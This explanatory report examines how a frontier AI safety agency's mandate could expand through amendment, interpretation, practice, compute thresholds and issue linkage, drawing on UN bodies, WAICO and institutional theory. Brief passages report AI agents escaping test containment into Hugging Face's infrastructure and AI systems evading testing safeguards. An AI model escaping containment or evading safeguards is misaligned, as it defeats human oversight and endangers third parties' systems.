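# How a Frontier AI Safety Mandate Could Expand into Broad Control over AI Use

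## What is a frontier AI safety mandate, and what would count as expanding it?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. One such model can write software, answer chemistry questions and draft a speech, and a better one replaces it within a year or so. Governments and researchers have proposed an international agency to keep these models from causing a catastrophe. States would create the agency by a treaty, which would serve as its charter and set its purposes and powers. The agency's mandate would be the subjects it may act on and the powers it may use on them. Stix (2021), in *Foundations for the Future*, a study of how to build institutions for AI, places the choice of mandate among the first that founders have to make and warns that institutions are difficult to change once they exist.

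A catastrophic risk is a risk of harm on a very large scale. Drafters set the threshold at different levels, and a lower threshold brings more risks under the mandate. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual worries: models that help people make chemical or biological weapons, models that write malicious code against critical infrastructure, and accidents with capable systems in high-stakes settings. Another worry is losing control of a system altogether. In July 2026, during a test, AI agents built by OpenAI escaped their containment and reached the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*, the UN's scientific panel on AI considered this one of the clearest warnings so far. The incident was not a catastrophe, but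 an agency that has to prevent catastrophes would have to act on warnings, and people disagree about what counts as a warning.

No international agency yet has binding power over frontier models. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) reports that on 23 November 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, was still asking member states to begin discussing a framework for AI risks. Two months earlier, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission had called for mandatory testing and a possible international oversight body, according to Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026). Twenty-nine states signed an agreement in July 2026 to set up a World AI Cooperation Organization, but the aims listed in Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) are broad, such as making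 AI beneficial, safe and fair, and include no power over any particular model. The binding duties that Biometric Update names come from California and the European Union. Evidence about how a frontier AI agency would behave therefore has to come from other organizations and from proposals.

The fear is that an agency with a narrow safety mandate ends up governing matters outside it. It might decide what people may publish or what a chatbot may tell them. It might divide computing power, or the income AI produces, among countries. Or it might supervise ordinary software, such as a hospital's scheduling tool or a small firm's coding assistant.

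People have openly proposed AI bodies with some of these jobs. The literature review *International AI Institutions* collects 49 proposals for new institutions, most made by 2023. In one, Chowdhury proposed a body with authority over the development, deployment and use of generative AI, including the power to halt all use of a model. Bremmer and Suleyman proposed a stability board that could censor uploads of highly dangerous models. The Elders, a group of former world leaders, wanted an institution to ensure poorer countries share in AI's benefits. A state that joined such a body would know what powers the body had. The harder case is an agency that gains the same powers under a charter that seemed to exclude them.

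### A specimen clause

Consider one sentence from a charter. The sentence is invented, and no government has proposed it:

> "The Agency shall prevent the development and use of AI systems that pose catastrophic risks, and may take the measures necessary to that end."

Four words in this mandate are broad enough to cover much more than a few dangerous models and the companies that train them, which is all that a quick reading suggests.

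A small number of companies develop frontier models, but billions of people use AI every day. Adding "use" to a mandate that covers only "development" would therefore let the agency regulate the companies' customers, and what those customers do with the output, as well as the companies themselves.

The word "systems" appears without "frontier" in front of it, so it could cover a frontier model, an application built on one, or a modest older model connected to a bank's network. There are sound safety reasons to read the word broadly. Biometric Update concludes from the 2026 incidents that an autonomous system's danger depends on its credentials, tools and network access as well as on the model inside it. An official who agreed would want to inspect a lot of software.

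The clause does not say how probable the "risks" must be or who judges them. Ho and colleagues list text and video generation alongside chemistry and synthetic biology among the capabilities that malicious actors could misuse across borders. They do not propose that an international agency should police text, and for disinformation they point to separate measures such as the European Union's Digital Services Act. Still, someone arguing that persuasive text poses a catastrophic risk could cite their list as some support.

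The word "necessary" is also ambiguous, since it can mean indispensable or merely useful. Suppose the agency must stop dangerous training runs. To find them, it needs to know who owns large numbers of AI chips, so it sets up a register. It learns from the register that some owners are untrustworthy, so it asks for a say in who may buy more chips. Each step is a plausible means of stopping dangerous training runs, but by the last one the agency is allocating computing power.

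Ho and colleagues had already identified this difficulty, listing "maintaining appropriate scope" among the key challenges for an international body that sets and monitors AI rules. They thought that such a body should concentrate on advanced systems that pose significant global risks, but that it would be hard in practice to decide which tools to leave uncontrolled, because AI, unlike nuclear materials or aviation, was in general use before anyone tried to regulate it internationally. *Look to the Skies*, a November 2026 essay on aviation as a model for AI rules, makes the same contrast with nuclear technology but groups aviation with AI, as part of daily life. Either way, the nuclear comparison that many proposals for an agency rely on is weakest on scope, since nuclear inspectors seldom have to decide whether ordinary office tools fall within their remit.

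### Five routes to a larger mandate

The most straightforward way to expand a mandate is formal amendment, in which the members rewrite the charter and ratify the new text. This process is slow and visible to everyone. States did something similar with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that they do not divert nuclear material to weapons, by adding new agreements around the existing agency. The IAEA was founded in 1957, took on a leading role against proliferation with the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, and gained stronger verification powers through the Additional Protocol of 1997. *International AI Institutions* reports this history as an objection to copying the IAEA, since forty years is a long time in AI, but the slowness is an advantage for anyone worried about an agency becoming too powerful.

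A mandate can expand through interpretation, when its text stays the same but officials read it more broadly. The standard example is the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments in financial trouble. Its officials work on whatever they judge critical to a country's economy, and that category has come to include climate, gender and social spending. *The Scope Expansion of International Organizations* (Liu, 2026) cites a former senior leader who said that the Fund's mandate had not changed, but its application had changed constantly. It also quotes an Australian Treasury paper on the difficulty with this approach: "The challenge is knowing when to stop". Almost anything affects an economy, and an AI safety mandate could be stretched in the same way, since almost anything with a computer in it may before long involve an AI system.

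A mandate can also expand through accumulated practice, without anyone announcing a new interpretation. Staff take up new tasks, the organization hires people who are good at them, and after some years the work looks normal. Liu tried to measure this with 630,500 job postings from 234 international organizations between 2007 and 2024, reasoning that job advertisements are a better guide to what an organization does than its charter. Liu found that staff frequently work outside the formal mandate. But the postings don't measure power, and hiring a climate economist does not in itself give an organization power over a state. In *To Reform the World*, Sinclair makes the stronger historical claim that international organizations have enlarged their powers without formally amending their founding treaties, and have used those powers to reshape states on a broadly Western, liberal model.

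A technical threshold can widen a mandate without any action by lawyers or staff. A compute threshold is an amount of computation, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer), above which a rule applies to a model. Suppose that only four companies can afford to cross it when the charter enters into force. As computing gets cheaper, forty could, and then four hundred. Training also becomes more efficient. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the computing cost of training a model to a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a model that costs $100 million to train today could be matched for $1 million in four years. An agency that wanted to keep controlling the same capability would have to keep lowering its threshold, and each cut would bring in smaller developers.

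Negotiators often join separate subjects in one agreement so that each party gains from it, a practice called issue linkage. A country with no frontier developer gains little from an agency that only inspects and forbids, so it asks for something in return. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that participants at the Barbados summit on AI safety, where Guterres made his November appeal, also proposed shared regional pools of graphics processors, the chips that run AI models, to give countries a basic level of computing power. They looked to governments, businesses and philanthropies for this, not to a safety agency. Ho and colleagues come closer to linking the subjects when they suggest that states might have to take part in a safety regime to get access to AI technology or computing resources, which would let whoever ran the scheme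 decide which states got them.

These routes can combine. A bargain may motivate an amendment, and a legal adviser may later cite a staff habit as grounds for a new interpretation. Because institutions are hard to change formally, as Stix notes, much of the pressure for change will probably go into the routes that need no formal approval.

### Expansion, drift and adaptation

Mandate expansion is any growth of a mandate, whether or not the member states formally agreed to it. Mandate drift is expansion through interpretation or practice, without a formal amendment. A power that members add to the charter and ratify is therefore not drift, though it may be unwise. The word "drift" also implies criticism, which can be unfair. Members sometimes want an organization to take up a new problem and see no need to amend the treaty, and "adaptation" is a better word for that.

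The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) shows how hard it can be to tell whether an agency or its member states drove the expansion of a mandate. The General Assembly founded UNDP in 1965 to help poor countries develop, with no environmental task. *Moving beyond Mandates* (2024), which draws on more than fifty interviews, traces how it came to work on the effects of climate change. Successive heads of UNDP decided whether to expand its work and then lobbied states to approve. James Gustave Speth, who took over in 1993, arrived with a plan for sustainable development, and the executive board endorsed it in 1996. On this account, UNDP took the initiative and states consented afterwards. But the chapter acknowledges that private meetings between states and UNDP left no accessible record, and some governments may have pushed for the change. States also had little reason to object, since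 UNDP gives out assistance. An AI agency that inspects data centers and forbids training runs would be asking its members to accept something much less welcome.

One way to sort such cases is to ask whether the states that ratified the charter would have refused this power if the drafters had included it. If so, the growth is objectionable drift; otherwise, it is adaptation.

The IMF illustrates why it can be hard to say what counts as expanding a mandate. In 2023, US Treasury official Jay Shambaugh urged the Fund to concentrate on macroeconomics and leave climate expertise to others. In 2025, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained that climate, gender and social policy were crowding out the Fund's core work. Liu takes such protests to mark the outer limit of what powerful members will tolerate. But these protests came from one member, and others may have welcomed the new work. They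 also came some eighty years after the Fund was founded, from people who had no part in founding it.

It makes sense, then, to ask the question about the states whose ratification the treaty needed. For a frontier AI agency, these would include the few countries whose companies build the leading models. The best evidence would come from the time of ratification: powers that negotiators proposed and then struck out, declarations that governments attached when they signed, and assurances that ministers gave their parliaments. Later approval by delegates on a governing board counts, but less than a fresh ratification, because a delegate can agree to things that a parliament would have rejected. Some mandate disputes will never get a principled answer. Martha's *Mandate Issues in the Activities of the International Fund for Agricultural Development* finds that questions of mandate sometimes constrain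 an organization, sometimes lead to demands that it act, and in some political circumstances are disregarded.

This question is easy to answer for some orders under the specimen clause. An order to stop training a model that had helped testers design a pathogen would clearly fall within the mandate, since this is what the states thought they were agreeing to, while an order to a social network to delete posts that criticize the agency would clearly expand it. A compute threshold that had come to cover a hospital's scheduling tool is less clear, because the states did write the number into the clause, even if none of them expected it to cover such a tool. The most difficult case may be an order to remove a dangerous model's weights, the numbers that make it work, from a public website. Many governments would probably have accepted that power if it had been stated plainly. Fewer would have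 accepted a power to remove an article that explains how to build the model, but the agency could defend both orders as measures "necessary" to prevent the same "use".

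## What have governments asked international AI bodies to do since 2023?

Outside the European Union, most of the international texts on AI that governments have agreed since 2023 cover the technology in general, from safety to culture and language, and the bodies they create study, discuss or assist. The leaders who want an institution for frontier models alone have so far asked only that states explore the idea. Governments seem willing to include almost any subject in a mandate as long as the powers are weak, and they would presumably want a much shorter list before granting strong ones. If so, a mandate deserves the most attention when its members agreed to a wide list of subjects while its powers were weak and added powers later.

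### The UN's advisory bodies

In October 2023, UN Secretary-General António Guterres set up a High-level Advisory Body on AI to study how the world should govern the technology. Its members served in a personal capacity, so their conclusions committed no government. Their interim report, in December 2023, listed seven functions that international institutions might perform, from scientific assessment to holding states to agreed norms. Their final report, the United Nations' *治理人工智能，助力造福人类* (2024) (*Governing AI for Humanity* in English), recommended mostly the less intrusive of these functions. It proposed a scientific panel, a regular policy dialogue, and money and training for countries with little AI capacity. The members did not recommend an agency with powers of inspection and enforcement, though they thought states might need one if the risks grew. According to Minkara (2026), they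 emphasized science because, after nearly a year of mapping gaps, they had concluded that international discussion needed a sounder factual basis.

The panel and the dialogue also appear in the Global Digital Compact, which the General Assembly adopted in September 2024. The Compact is a political declaration and is not legally binding. It covers digital policy as a whole, including internet access, data, online safety and AI.

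Governments then took eleven months to settle what the two bodies could do. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), resolution 79/325, requires a Scientific Panel of 40 experts to report once a year on the "opportunities, risks and impacts" of AI. The report draws on existing research and must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", and the Panel can add shorter briefs on topics it chooses. The resolution gives the Panel no right to test a model, demand documents from a company or tell a government what to do.

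The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is an annual meeting of governments and other interested parties that lasts at most two days. Its seven headings are safe and trustworthy systems; help for countries that lack computing power and skills; the social, economic, ethical, cultural, linguistic and technical implications of AI; the compatibility of different approaches to governing it; human rights; transparency and human oversight; and open-source software, data and models. These headings seem to cover almost any question about AI, but the output of each meeting is a summary by its two chairs.

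The Panel and the Dialogue have one express exclusion, military AI, which negotiators tightened during drafting. The June 2025 draft, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities* (2025), mentioned the "non-military domain" only in describing the Compact. By the United Nations draft of 17 July, negotiators had applied the limit to both bodies, and the Assembly kept it. The change is good evidence of what states would and would not accept. But the limit sits in the preamble, which lawyers usually treat as a guide to the operative paragraphs rather than as a rule of its own. It also depends on purpose, since it excludes AI "for military purposes", and a model that can find flaws in a hospital's software can also find them in an enemy's.

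The Panel has already used its freedom to choose topics. In September 2026 it published an account of the July incident at Hugging Face, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). That topic was well within "risks", but under the same resolution a panel with other interests could also have written about AI and employment, or AI and propaganda.

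### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, a year before 29 states signed its founding agreement. The UN General Assembly created the UN's Panel and Dialogue by resolution, and its resolutions can't bind states on such matters. WAICO will have a treaty, so its members could have given it binding powers, but the official accounts of the agreement don't mention any.

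WAICO's stated aims are very broad. According to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), it is to promote cooperation between countries and the global governance of AI, and to "ensure" that the technology develops in a healthy and orderly way. The RCC, a communications body of former Soviet states, describes WAICO in more practical terms. It says the objectives include wider access to AI technologies and services, along with safe, ethical and trustworthy AI. It lists the main functions as harmonizing technical standards, making different systems work together and supporting open-source development.

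"Ensure" is a stronger verb than "promote", and an organization responsible for ensuring that AI develops in an orderly way could claim an interest in almost any AI product. For now, the functions on the RCC's list are all forms of help or coordination. But WAICO's technical standards could still gain some force if members wrote them into national law or state buyers insisted on them. A company that sold a translation app in those countries would then have to comply, even though WAICO had no power to give it orders.

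Stan's *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (2026) reported that WAICO's founding members included Russia, Brazil, Serbia, Cuba and Venezuela, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries. Brunei, Iran, Sudan, Togo and Vietnam then signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reported that by 10 November WAICO had 38 founding members and China had become the first to approve the agreement. WAICO was still preparing to become fully operational at that point, and it planned to focus on practical partnerships and on building capacity in poorer countries. It has no track record yet that would show how its officials will interpret their mandate.

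### The Call for Control

Finland and Norway backed a much narrower request in September 2026. Twenty-two political leaders, from 20 countries and the European Commission, signed the version published by the President of the Republic of Finland as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). It stayed open to further endorsements, which may explain why counts of the signatories differ. The leaders were concerned about frontier models and cited recent cases in which AI systems had evaded testing safeguards and entered real-world systems without authorization. They asked UN member states to explore creating an institution "able to set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

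Each of these functions could be weak or strong. The leaders did not say whether the standards would be binding. "Enable verification" could mean sending inspectors into a data center or supplying methods for states to check one another. The leaders also left open what states could decide once convened.

A capability threshold depends on what a model can do, such as whether it can break into a secure network without human help, and not on how much computation went into training it. This keeps the rules from covering ever weaker models as computing gets cheaper. But somebody has to choose the capabilities and judge whether a model has reached them, and the body that sets the standards is the obvious candidate. It would then decide when its own members had to meet. That power is modest, but it would grow if states later attached duties to crossing a threshold.

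The Call is narrower than the specimen clause in most respects. Its signatories did not ask for an institution that would "prevent" anything or take whatever measures were "necessary". They asked companies for mandatory testing before release, and governments and regional organizations for common standards and incident reporting. But they did not list any exclusions, so nothing in the text would stop the institution's standards from extending to speech or ordinary software. They also wanted oversight that would not widen "the gap between countries in access to the benefits of AI". Sharing those benefits is not one of the institution's three functions, but a negotiator would start from a document that already includes it.

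No American or Chinese leader signed, which matters a great deal for an institution meant to verify frontier models. Kazakhstan signed and is also a founding member of WAICO, so at least one government sees no conflict between a narrow safety institution and a broad organization for cooperation.

### The Security Council briefing

Two days after the Call, on 23 September 2026, the Security Council held its first meeting devoted to safety risks from increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. The Council already has a very wide mandate to maintain international peace and security, and the UN Charter lets it impose obligations on every member state. France, which held the presidency, had to explain why frontier AI belonged there. According to the Center on International Cooperation, it argued that AI makes dangerous expertise in cyber, biological and chemical fields easier to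 obtain. This is a way to enlarge a mandate by interpretation, without amending the Charter, and the argument is fairly persuasive because the Council has long dealt with weapons of mass destruction.

*UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's Scientific Panel, called for the licensing of frontier AI. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) adds that he asked for a common definition of an AI incident and a shared system for reporting them. He named catastrophic misuse, loss of control and concentration of power as the main threats. An agency with a mandate to prevent concentration of power would have reason to go well beyond testing models and examine who owns AI companies, who buys their services and how governments use them.

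Bengio's part in the meeting also shows that restricting an organization's reports may do little to restrict its members. The Panel's annual report must be non-prescriptive, but the resolution does not stop a co-chair from recommending a licensing system in a speech, as Bengio did. Although his speech did not commit the Panel, a government worried about mandate drift would still notice that the UN's most prominent AI scientist had gone from assessing risks to proposing a regulator.

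The heads of two frontier companies asked for less. Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted common standards for measuring capabilities and assessing risks, and fast channels for reporting incidents. Dario Amodei of Anthropic suggested ways for states to evaluate frontier models and narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. It is unsurprising that both men preferred limited measures, since a strong agency would regulate their companies. Still, of the proposals made at the meeting, Amodei's proposed ban most clearly combined a narrow subject with a firm prohibition.

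### The United States, China and the Secretary-General

The United States had objected to the UN's role well before this meeting. In February 2026 it forced a recorded vote on appointing the 40 members of the Scientific Panel and lost 117 to 2, with only Paraguay on its side. Its representative called the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026). She urged the UN to return to its "core missions" of peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and not to "regulate or stifle" technologies that economic and strategic competition would depend on. American allies in Europe and Asia voted for the appointments, as did Russia and China, according to Broadband Breakfast's *UN Approves Scientific Panel on Impact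 of AI, U.S. Votes 'No'*. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and Ukraine objected to the expert Russia had nominated, not to the Panel's mandate.

Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, put the objection more bluntly eight days later at a summit in New Delhi. "We totally reject global governance of AI," he said, according to AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026). In September he warned the Security Council that dialogue there and elsewhere "cannot be allowed to drift towards global governance", as quoted in dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*. He argued that each country's own representatives should make its rules. MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council* also quotes him as saying, "A prosperous future will not be secured by a global regulator."

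The charge of overreach is weak when applied to the Panel, which can only summarize research and does not regulate anybody. The appeal to core missions also fits poorly with Kratsios's speech, since he gave it in the part of the UN responsible for peace and security. The warning about drift is harder to dismiss. The chairs of the second Dialogue, in 2027, have to seek "common understandings on priority areas for international artificial intelligence governance" and feed them into a review of the Compact. At that review, the Assembly can reconsider the terms of both bodies and could end them or ask them to do more.

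The American position allows some cooperation on narrow subjects. Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, said in June that the administration was still talking with allies about joint responses to certain security threats, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026). The Center on International Cooperation also notes a narrow deal between the United States and China on AI incidents.

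China wants the UN to be the "main channel" for governing AI. Its foreign ministry gives equal emphasis to development and security, according to Global Times' *China's AI firms DeepSeek, Moonshot invited to attend UN Security Council meeting*. The Global AI Governance Initiative, which China (2025) submitted to a UN commission, also pairs the two. When the General Assembly appointed the Panel, China's representative asked it to make capacity-building a "core issue". At the Security Council, Ambassador Fu Cong accused "certain major Powers" of seeking to keep their technological edge through monopoly. He called for open-source cooperation and said that AI should not become a game for rich countries and rich people.

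At a meeting about AI and international security, Fu also said that technology companies should counter misinformation and hate speech, which shows how easily a discussion of security can extend to content. But China also worries about expanding mandates. In another Council debate, according to El Balad's *الصين*, Fu asked states to protect every country's right to use technology for peaceful purposes and to avoid stretching the concept of national security too far. Unlike Kratsios, who objected to a global body telling the leading country what to do, Fu was concerned about controls that keep technology from other countries.

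Guterres has argued mainly for universal participation. He told the Shanghai conference that launched WAICO that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies", according to KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). He also called WAICO a "natural development" of China's 2023 initiative, so he doesn't seem to insist that the UN do everything itself. In September 2026 he named runaway AI as one of three existential threats, along with the climate crisis and deepening inequalities, and his November appeal for talks on a framework followed from that. As head of the UN, he has an institutional reason to favor a process that includes every member, but poorer countries widely support his argument. Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China at the vote on the Panel, asked for "comprehensive international frameworks" that would include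 developing countries fairly. A mandate that satisfied these countries would be difficult to confine to catastrophic risk.

### Do broad subjects go with weak powers?

Governments have given some of the bodies created specifically for AI a long list of subjects, probably because nothing binding follows from it. A delegation that cares about languages or open-source software can add that subject to the agenda of the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and other delegations have little reason to object.

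International AI governance has no example yet of the other half of the pattern, in which states grant strong powers over narrow subjects. The institution in the Call for Control comes closest, but it is only a proposal, and its powers are undecided. A narrow subject also does not guarantee strong powers, since two countries can agree only to discuss AI incidents.

The Security Council is an exception because its subject is very broad and it can bind every UN member. The great powers accept this because they have a veto. The United States and China can each block any decision on AI that they dislike, so neither has to rely on the wording of the mandate for protection. The voting rules of a frontier AI agency may therefore matter as much as the list of subjects it covers.

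The risk of a broad body acquiring strong powers is also greater with WAICO than with the UN's AI bodies. The Panel and the Dialogue would need a treaty before they could bind states, and governments would have to ratify it openly. WAICO will have a treaty from the start, and its stated aims include the word "ensure", so its officials and members could more easily enlarge its role by interpretation if they wanted to.

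| Body or text | Subjects covered | Binding powers |
|---|---|---|
| High-level Advisory Body (2023–2024) | International governance of AI as a whole | None; recommendations only |
| Global Digital Compact (2024) | Digital policy, including AI; non-military only | None |
| Scientific Panel (2025) | Opportunities, risks and impacts of AI; non-military only | None; its annual report must be non-prescriptive |
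| Global Dialogue (2025) | Seven headings, from safety to culture and open-source models; non-military only | None; the chairs write a summary |
| World AI Cooperation Organization (signed 2026) | AI cooperation and governance, access, standards and safety | None in the official accounts |
| Institution in the Call for Control (proposed 2026) | Frontier AI models | Undecided; standards, verification and convening states |
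| UN Security Council | Any threat to international peace and security | Yes, subject to veto; the September 2026 meeting was a briefing |

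## Why would an agency, or its member states, extend its reach?

International agencies tend to grow when officials propose new work that a powerful member already cares about and the other members can't agree to stop it. They seldom grow when all their members object. A frontier AI agency's reach would therefore depend on who chose its staff and how many states were needed to reverse a decision, as well as on the wording of its charter.

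### Delegation and its costs

Political scientists usually approach this problem with principal-agent theory, borrowed largely from economics, in which a principal gives a task to an agent that may have aims of its own. In *Delegation under anarchy* (2006), Hawkins, Lake and colleagues apply the theory to international organizations, with member states as the principals and the organization as their agent. They define delegation as a conditional grant of authority to act on the principal's behalf, limited in time or scope, which the principal can revoke. By this definition, AI companies would not be principals of an AI agency, however much they influenced it, because they could neither grant nor revoke its authority.

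States delegate when they expect to gain more than they lose. An organization can supply expertise that governments lack, help settle their disputes and make their promises more credible. A government that wouldn't let a rival's officials into its data centers might admit inspectors from a neutral agency. But states must pay to supervise the agency, and they bear the damage when it acts against their wishes. Hawkins and colleagues argue that states become less likely to delegate as their preferences diverge, or when the voting rules don't match the distribution of power.

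Agency slack is independent action that an agent takes against its principals' wishes. It can be shirking, when officials put in too little effort, or slippage, when they shift policy toward their own preferences. AI inspectors would be shirking if they skipped difficult tests. An example of slippage would be using a register of AI chips to steer chips toward countries the inspectors thought deserving. Shirking doesn't extend a mandate, so evidence of slack is not always evidence of expansion.

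States can limit an agency's departures from its mandate by screening the people they appoint, monitoring their work and punishing violations. These controls can also stop an agency from doing its job. The Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, for example, inspects states that have renounced those weapons. *Moving beyond Mandates* reports that the United States ousted the organization's head after he insisted on inspecting the United States as thoroughly as other members.

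Hawkins and colleagues also separate discretion from autonomy. Discretion is the freedom that states deliberately give an agent when they set a goal without saying how to reach it. Autonomy is how freely the agent can still act once the states' controls are in place. UN weapons inspectors in Iraq had a lot of discretion, since they chose which sites to visit and how to gather evidence, but constant pressure from the United States and other Security Council members left them little autonomy. The specimen clause, with its "measures necessary to that end", would give an AI agency great discretion, but the agency's autonomy would depend on how closely members watched it.

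However, closer monitoring may not reduce slack proportionately. Jankauskas, Knill and Bayerlein (2024) point out in *More control–less agency slack?* that agents differ in how much effort they put into getting around controls. Two agencies under the same rules could behave quite differently, and the theory so far doesn't explain what their officials want.

### Why officials might want more work

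Many who use principal-agent theory assume that officials want bigger budgets, more tasks and more freedom. Michael Barnett and Martha Finnemore's explanation depends less on self-interest. In their 2004 book, quoted in *Moving beyond Mandates*, they argue that conscientious officials soon find "they need to reach outside the narrow compartments in which we place them". An official whose job was to prevent AI-assisted biological attacks would notice that an attacker needs more than a model. She might want to know who orders synthetic DNA, then who rents cloud computing, then which research papers explain the missing steps. She could end up proposing controls on publishing while sincerely trying to prevent attacks.

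Barnett and Finnemore's 1999 article adds that professional staff tend to share the same training and outlook, according to the summary in *When Do International Organizations Engage in Agency Slack?* (Heldt, Mello and colleagues, 2022). This insulates them from outside criticism, especially where success is hard to measure. The problem would be acute for an AI safety agency. A year without a catastrophe could mean that its controls worked or that the danger was small, and its staff would naturally prefer to think the controls worked. A near miss would give them grounds to ask for more controls.

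Leaders do not always seek growth, though. When Mark Malloch-Brown took over UNDP in 1999, the organization was short of money and, he thought, spread across too many subjects. He disbanded its forestry program, discontinued posts in transport and sustainable development, and set out to cut the headquarters policy bureau from 250 people to fewer than 120. The executive board followed him, and in 2000 it dropped the environment as a core priority. Two later heads, Kemal Derviş and Helen Clark, took UNDP in the opposite direction, and the board followed again. *Moving beyond Mandates* concludes that heads of organizations weigh the money on offer, how a new problem connects to their existing work, and their sense of duty, and can reach different answers.

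Staff can resist expansion too. Many at the UN's refugee agency were initially reluctant to take up the cause of "climate refugees". This counts against the view that bureaucracies grow by nature, but it gives little assurance to the states that create an agency, because a cautious first director may have an ambitious successor.

### Three states with a veto

An agency can expand even when most of its members object. Suppose that three states rate the breadth of a mandate from 0, meaning no agency, to 10. They prefer breadths of 2, 4 and 7, and each dislikes a mandate more the further it is from its own preference. The agency's officials want 9, and they can broaden the mandate by reading the charter generously.

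If reversal needs unanimity, any breadth from 2 to 7 is safe. At 5, for instance, the state that prefers 7 would veto a cut. Above 7, all three states would want a cut, and the officials could lose a lot by overreaching. The three could agree to cut a mandate of 9 to just over 5, for example, because the state that prefers 7 would rather have any breadth between 5 and 9 than 9 itself. Officials who foresee this will settle at 7.

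If any two of the three states can reset the mandate, it returns to 4, because the states that prefer 2 and 4 would vote to narrow a broader mandate, and the states that prefer 4 and 7 would vote to broaden a narrower one.

The same example shows why founders might not foresee this. The state that prefers a breadth of 2 would rather have no agency than one with a breadth above 4, so it would refuse to ratify a broader charter. The three states might therefore agree on a breadth of 4 and later end up with 7. That is objectionable drift, since one of the ratifying states would have refused a breadth of 7.

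States often insist on a veto to protect themselves, and a veto over new powers does that. If officials needed every member's approval before taking on anything new, the mandate in this example would stay at 4. But a veto over reversing an expansion protects the agency and the member that most favors its expansion. Giving that veto to more states can't lower the ceiling, and it raises the ceiling if one of them prefers a mandate broader than 7.

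In practice, member states have other remedies, some of which need no one else's consent. A state can withhold its contributions or leave. At the World Trade Organization (WTO), several American administrations blocked the appointment of judges to the Appellate Body, which hears appeals in trade disputes, arguing that the body was making its own rules. A charter that expired unless every member renewed it would also let a single state end an expansion.

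### Growth tends to follow the most powerful member

Liu used job postings to test whether organizations expand in the direction their staff prefer or the direction their most powerful member prefers. Liu treated the member with the largest economy as the most powerful, and counted references to AI in that country's speeches to the UN General Assembly to see whether its interest in AI grew after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Liu used a method called difference-in-differences, which compares the change in one group with the change in another so that trends common to both cancel out. The comparison group was 24 organizations whose work had little to do with AI, such as the UN's joint program on HIV/AIDS.

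In organizations whose main power had become more interested, the share of advertised work devoted to AI and telecommunications rose by about 24 percentage points relative to the comparison group. Liu found no such expansion in the other organizations. The results for climate change were similar. After the negotiations that led to the 2015 Paris Agreement, the climate share rose by about 27 points in organizations whose main power had made the issue a higher priority, and did not rise in the others.

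Organizations also contracted when their leading state lost interest. In the year after Donald Trump won the 2016 election, development organizations whose largest member economy was the United States cut their climate share by about 26 points relative to organizations led by other states. Across all US-led organizations, the fall was about 9 points and not statistically significant.

The climate findings are more convincing than the AI finding. Liu combined AI with telecommunications because AI accounted for well under 1 percent of advertised work across all organizations. Most of the measured growth was probably in telecommunications. Liu also classified the United States, China and Indonesia as uninterested in global AI governance, although their speeches mentioned AI. The reasons are sensible (the United States, for example, favored domestic and voluntary measures), but the result depends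 partly on a judgment about the United States and China, the two countries that matter most to a frontier AI agency.

Liu's evidence suggests that officials usually act before states tell them to. In 342,812 funding records for 90 organizations, Liu did not find that money earmarked for climate came before climate work, as it should have if donors were directing the expansion. Interviews with 14 people who had worked at 11 organizations suggested the same. A former senior official at the IMF explained its move into climate and health by saying that it "always need[s] to be relevant". At the Caribbean Development Bank, however, staff and many member states wanted more private-sector lending, but the idea made little progress because Canada was not interested. The bank did more work on gender, which was a Canadian priority.

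Money plays a larger role in the history of UNDP. In the early 2000s, UNDP had no projects for adapting to climate change. By October 2013, after states had set up several new climate funds, it had 193. Outside funding had also kept its environmental staff employed through Malloch-Brown's cuts. The two accounts are compatible if money does more to sustain an expansion than to start one.

A powerful state may welcome or use an agency's expansion, since an organization it already dominates is easier to steer than a new one. Japan, which has great influence at the Asian Development Bank, integrated its own low-carbon technology scheme into the bank. If the largest member of an AI agency worried about foreign propaganda, the agency's officials would have reason to offer help before anyone asked, and they might sincerely describe the work as safety. Other members could then find that an agency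 they had joined to prevent catastrophes was monitoring political speech, though no government had openly proposed this.

### Staffing rules and the wording of the mandate

Heldt and colleagues compared 16 UN institutions, counting the World Tourism Organization twice because it had reorganized. Slack is hard to observe, so they looked for signs that states had reacted to it by hiring an outside evaluator, creating a monitoring committee, or cutting the budget or staff. They used qualitative comparative analysis, a method for finding combinations of conditions that regularly accompany an outcome.

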